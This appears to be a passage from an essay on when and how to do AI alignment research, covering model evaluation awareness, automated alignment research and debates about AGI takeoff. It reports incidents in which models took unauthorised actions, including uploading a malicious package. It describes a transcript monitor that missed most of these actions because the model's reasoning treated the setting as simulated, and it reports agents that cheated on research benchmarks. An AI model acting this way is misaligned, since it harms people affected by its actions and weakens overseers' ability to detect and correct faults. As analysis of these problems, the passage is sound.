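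A developer who checked only the model's answers to questions might conclude that it understood the limits of its task and would respect them. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they would need details of the training to know. The replay compares answers with actions, and different models with one another, but it doesn't compare one model before and after a fix, so it can't show that any particular fix hid the fault.

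The newest Anthropic model in the replay, Opus 5.5, produced no attacks that the researchers could analyse. They think it may have behaved better partly because it noticed that it might be in an alignment test. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the result.

Anthropic had run into similar difficulties in September 2026, when it investigated four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic then built a simulated task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Anthropic found no single cause of what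 it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way favours carrying on. But adding more alignment exercises to training reduced such reasoning on a test the training hadn't included, which suggests the models learned more than how to pass familiar tests.

The lower rates are still hard to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions only when their reasoning described the environment as simulated, which it was. Models seem more willing to do harm when they believe the world is fake, but less willing when they believe someone is testing their alignment. A simulated test can therefore overstate or understate how dangerous a model would be in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This advice doesn't help evaluators decide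 how much to trust a good result.

Good results may be getting harder to trust. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for how often a model internally treats a situation as a test and lets this shape a substantive choice. This happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic published little or nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Similarly, UK AISI found that two Claude models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out the possibility that they behaved well because they recognised the test.

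The clearest example of a fault escaping detection comes from the incident with the malicious package. When Anthropic ran one of its after-the-fact transcript monitors on the incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. As far as Anthropic could tell, no fix had produced this fault, since biased reasoning didn't become more common during training. But developers who relied on that monitor to find behaviour to correct would have missed nearly all of it. They could then have trained away the failures the monitor did catch and seen fewer alarms, while this fault remained.

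Access to real systems clearly helped with diagnosis. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It added such a test afterwards, and researchers could rerun the failures with altered evidence, which nobody could have done with a theory alone. Finding a remedy was slower and less certain. Anthropic had newer models with lower rates of harmful action before it could explain why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. In an endgame of the kind Byrnes expects, a developer in the same position might have to base its deployment decision on the lower rate.

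## What should be done now if AI can do much of the safety research later?

Byrnes's case for starting early mostly assumes that people will do the research. If AI systems did most of it, starting late might do less harm, but there could also be a new reason to hurry. A reader gave one such reason in a comment on *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, and also proposed there that the endgame starts when AI can do half of 2022's research work.

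OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were perhaps the only three companies with access to the most powerful models at the time. The commenter thought Anthropic was largely focused on safety, so if automated research began immediately, about a third of it might be safety research. Two years later, two more large technology companies and three startups might have similar models and little interest in safety, which would reduce the share to about an eighth.

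Suppose AI systems do a total amount of research R before AGI arrives, whenever they start. An early start yields R/3 of safety research and a late one R/8, so waiting loses 5R/24, or about 0.21R. But waiting also gives human researchers two more years. If, say, 500 people work on safety, they do 1,000 more person-years of research. The early start is then better if R is more than 4,800 person-years of equally good work. R would easily exceed that in the commenter's most extreme scenario, where the year before AGI contains more scientific research than all of human history.

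The amount of automated research, R, might not be the same in both cases. Computing power grows, so a late start could have more of it, and with 2.7 times as much it would produce as much safety work as the early start. Alternatively, AGI might arrive after a fixed amount of automated capabilities research, C. The early start would then produce C/2 of safety research and the late one C/7, a gap of about 0.36C. The shares are also very rough, because they are based on the assumptions that all the companies are equally productive and that Anthropic works only on safety, although it has since released a series of increasingly capable models.

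The commenter listed several assumptions behind the argument:

- AI systems short of AGI can do useful alignment research, or speed it up significantly.
- Their work makes up a large part of the alignment research that happens before AGI, or at least improves the ratio of good alignment research to capabilities research.
- They are either not trying to overthrow humanity or unable to do so, even through the research they produce.
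- People who care about safety can do something to make automation come sooner.

The commenter saw the first assumption as one of the main points of disagreement and worried that companies would automate the easy parts of alignment research and miss the central ones.

### Byrnes's answer

Byrnes's 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* contains an answer, although he didn't write it as a reply to this comment. He thinks that once a new, brain-like kind of AI does anything impressive, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research will turn it into superintelligence. *AI 2027*, which forecasts that LLMs will get there, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI would go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and it might take almost no time if a single training run were enough.

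His reason is that LLMs get most of their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful early but helps them little beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to start from scratch. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to far surpass any human. By the time such an AI looked relevant, most of the work of developing it would be done.

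These numbers give the commenter's argument very little support. If C is at most 30 person-years, the early start gains at most about 11 person-years of safety research, which a dozen people could do in a year.

Byrnes also doubts that the new AI would do the research well. An unaligned AI wouldn't care about solving alignment, so at best it would try to impress people, which wrong ideas about alignment sometimes do, and at worst it would try to deceive them. He also expects that by the time it could contribute to alignment research, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for it. He therefore wants people to work out technical alignment, and protocols for testing an AI in isolation, before the new kind of AI looks relevant at all.

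LLMs might still do the research first. Byrnes favours using them where possible, but he expected them to remain ordinary productivity tools, like programming software or Google, and never to become autonomous researchers.

### What AI researchers had done by 2026

That expectation looks doubtful because, in experiments, AI agents have proposed, tested and improved methods for alignment problems largely by themselves. Such agents could still fail Byrnes's test for AGI, since researchers chose the problem and the score to improve, while an AI running a company would have to set many of its own goals.

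Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles supervising an AI smarter than oneself. A small model labels training examples, often wrongly, and the agents must use its labels to train a larger model. Their score is the share of the performance gap that they recover:

(trained large model − small model) / (large model trained on correct labels − small model)

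Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for roughly $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks. But the team tried another of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tested them on a small model, with about half an hour of training per attempt. The agents saw scores but no test questions, and one benchmark was hidden from them entirely. For all ten faults,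 the model trained with the leading method scored better on the hidden benchmark than the untrained model. The methods also helped on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas. This comparison favours the agents because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 noisy results. The result is stronger evidence that agents can search cheaply through many plausible methods than that they have better ideas than people.

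Chen and colleagues caught and excluded cheating by agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and others hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. In the earlier experiment, agents noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was often correct, which let them score well without using the small model's labels properly. This behaviour fits Byrnes's worry about AI that only tries to impress. Clear rules and access to the code helped the researchers catch it, but they may not have those advantages on harder problems.

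### Why checkable proofs may not carry over

If an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, so mathematicians don't have to trust the AI. They only need to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly in that language. Nobody has a comparable formal statement of what it means for an AI to be safe, let alone a way to check a proof of it.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, which lack clear standards of success. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an honesty test on today's models reveals about a more powerful successor. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss,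 even if the agents aren't scheming.

Another fuzzy task is combining many results into one estimate of risk. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing that a model is scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. But if they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and none of them can detect scheming when the assumption is false, that chance rises to about 10%. Agents with the same weights and training data may share many such assumptions.

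Physicists abandoned the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, because experiments contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not get to correct a mistake this way, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that developers can judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue and can try again after a failure. Capabilities research may therefore be easier to automate than alignment research.

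The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he proposes starting with work that people can check through experiments or formal methods, such as detecting scheming. AI systems could do a huge amount of this work, and the results would help people judge conceptual research, which they mostly have to evaluate by thinking it through. His intermediate goal is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build this AI first, and would probably finish sooner.

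The experiments by Wen and Chen and their colleagues support the first step of Carlsmith's plan, because they show agents improving scores that people chose in advance. They provide much less evidence about the second step, where nobody has a reliable score.

Carlsmith also expects that any AI able to escape human control could do expert-level alignment research, so someone will probably have such an AI for at least a short while before a catastrophe. Byrnes could accept this and still reject the plan, since he expects the same AI to be able to invent superintelligence easily. They disagree partly about how much time developers would have to use the AI for alignment research before someone invented superintelligence. Carlsmith agrees that they might not have enough, so he considers restraint on capabilities extremely important.

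### How much research can happen at once?

Even trustworthy AI researchers would need some calendar time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements. In Trammell's model, progress depends on either research effort or the technology for dividing up the work and combining the results, whichever is scarcer.

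AI agents can share code and results without years of training, but copies of one model tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr, who thought differently, may have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

Trammell is writing about research in general, but the model also affects the argument about a third and an eighth. Suppose alignment researchers can use at most P of automated research before AGI arrives. An early start then gives them the smaller of R/3 and P, and a late start the smaller of R/8 and P. If R/8 is more than P, the early start gains nothing and loses two years of human work, some of which might have raised P, for example by finding better ways to coordinate agents.

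The same limits apply to capabilities research. They could lengthen the endgame if superintelligence takes millions of person-years of automated work, but would make little difference if it takes 30 person-years, as Byrnes expects. Faster or more insightful AI might also shorten the long stretches of conceptual work in Soares's model, but Trammell notes that people have barely studied how far research can run in parallel.

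### Choosing a problem

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest tests for deciding which problems can wait for later AI. They see limited value in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster, because the early work only helps until the AI arrives. But they think people should start early if a problem will arise before AI can handle it, if an opportunity to act will close, or if the work has long delays. For example, treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up dramatically.

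These tests are for problems other than alignment, and MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that an aligned superintelligence will be available to help. That assumption can't justify postponing alignment itself, but the tests are still useful for comparing alignment projects. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend preparing for AI assistance, for instance by collecting data and writing well-defined questions. Wen and colleagues think that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If so, researchers who expect AI to do most of the work can still design evaluations now.

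Byrnes chose his research problem to suit the endgame he expects, in which the developers of a brain-like AGI have a slot in their code for a reward function, the rule that determines what training rewards, and don't know what to put in it. They can try something obvious with weak systems, switch the AI off when it misbehaves and try again, but one failed attempt with a powerful system could be catastrophic. Byrnes hopes developers who notice this in time will find a literature with clear explanations and workable ideas, and he is trying to write it.

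Byrnes has two rough approaches, and he thinks both have severe problems. Developers could give an AI good desires and hope these survive as it continues to learn, but new knowledge and new options may change what it does with them. Or they could base the reward function on human social instincts such as compassion. He worries that those instincts only have good effects in agents that think at human speed and live in a human society with some balance of power. For 2026, he planned to keep trying to solve the problem or prove that it has no solution. He would do this partly by writing outline code for reward functions and working out which parts someone could test in advance.

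Byrnes finds this much harder than neuroscience, partly because neuroscientists have plenty of experimental evidence, while nobody has a brain-like AGI to study. This gives some support to the critics who doubted that conceptual work could get far without real systems. But if he is right about takeoff, anyone who waits for one will have at most two years.

Researchers who expect LLMs to become AGI can already study early versions of it. Byrnes's 2023 post allows that, for them, the endgame may have begun. In 2025 Byrnes estimated that probably more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance expected a smooth path from LLMs to superintelligence. He thinks different researchers should prepare for different kinds of AGI, and that the brain-like kind gets far too little attention.

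Google DeepMind's plan is mostly designed for the LLM case. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on safety measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods. They defer work on goal drift, new risks from superintelligence, and capabilities beyond the next several increases in scale. They also recommend some investment in slower research, including agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) and formal methods. They support automating alignment research when feasible to speed it up, but automation is not their primary aim.

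They defer these problems because they expect no large jump in capabilities without a large increase in computing power or research effort. If they are right, developers could test their methods and find mistaken assumptions as AI improves. Byrnes expects a large jump without such an increase, and there may be no time for the deferred work afterward.

The table applies three questions to three sample projects under both views. The first project is Byrnes's, the second is the kind that Chen and colleagues automated, and the third comes from the problem of shared assumptions that Bowkis and colleagues describe. The table's judgements are inferences from the arguments above.

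| Project | Expected route to AGI | Does it need the real system? | Serial time | Could it change what gets built? | When to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing reward functions for brain-like AGI | Brain-like | Only for final tests | Years | Yes, by giving developers something to put in the slot | Now |
| | LLMs | The relevant system may never exist | Years | Probably not | Now, by a few people as insurance |
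| Training deception out of LLMs | Brain-like | Yes, and it doesn't exist | Days or weeks per method | Probably not | Low priority |
| | LLMs | Yes, and early versions exist | Days or weeks per method | Yes, the next model | Now, with AI doing much of the work |
| Combining safety evidence that shares assumptions | Brain-like | Only for final tests | Probably years | Only if developers stop to use it | Now |
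| | LLMs | Only for final tests | Probably years | Yes, by preventing a release | Now, led by people |

The usefulness of the second project depends most on which view is right. The project suits automation because benchmarks for deception already exist. David Africa notes that how soon AI can take over a type of research depends on whether data is available and whether someone has stated the problem in a form LLMs can work on. A person who expects LLMs to become AGI could therefore contribute more by writing a better test for deception than by proposing another training method. If AGI comes from a different algorithm, both may be of little use.

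The third project is worth starting under either view. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on finished research that an AI hasn't seen in training, so that people can check the AI's judgement against known answers. The results would be useful for any kind of AI whose safety people have to judge from indirect evidence. They would be less useful in the takeoff Byrnes expects, because superintelligence might arrive while developers were still running their first tests.
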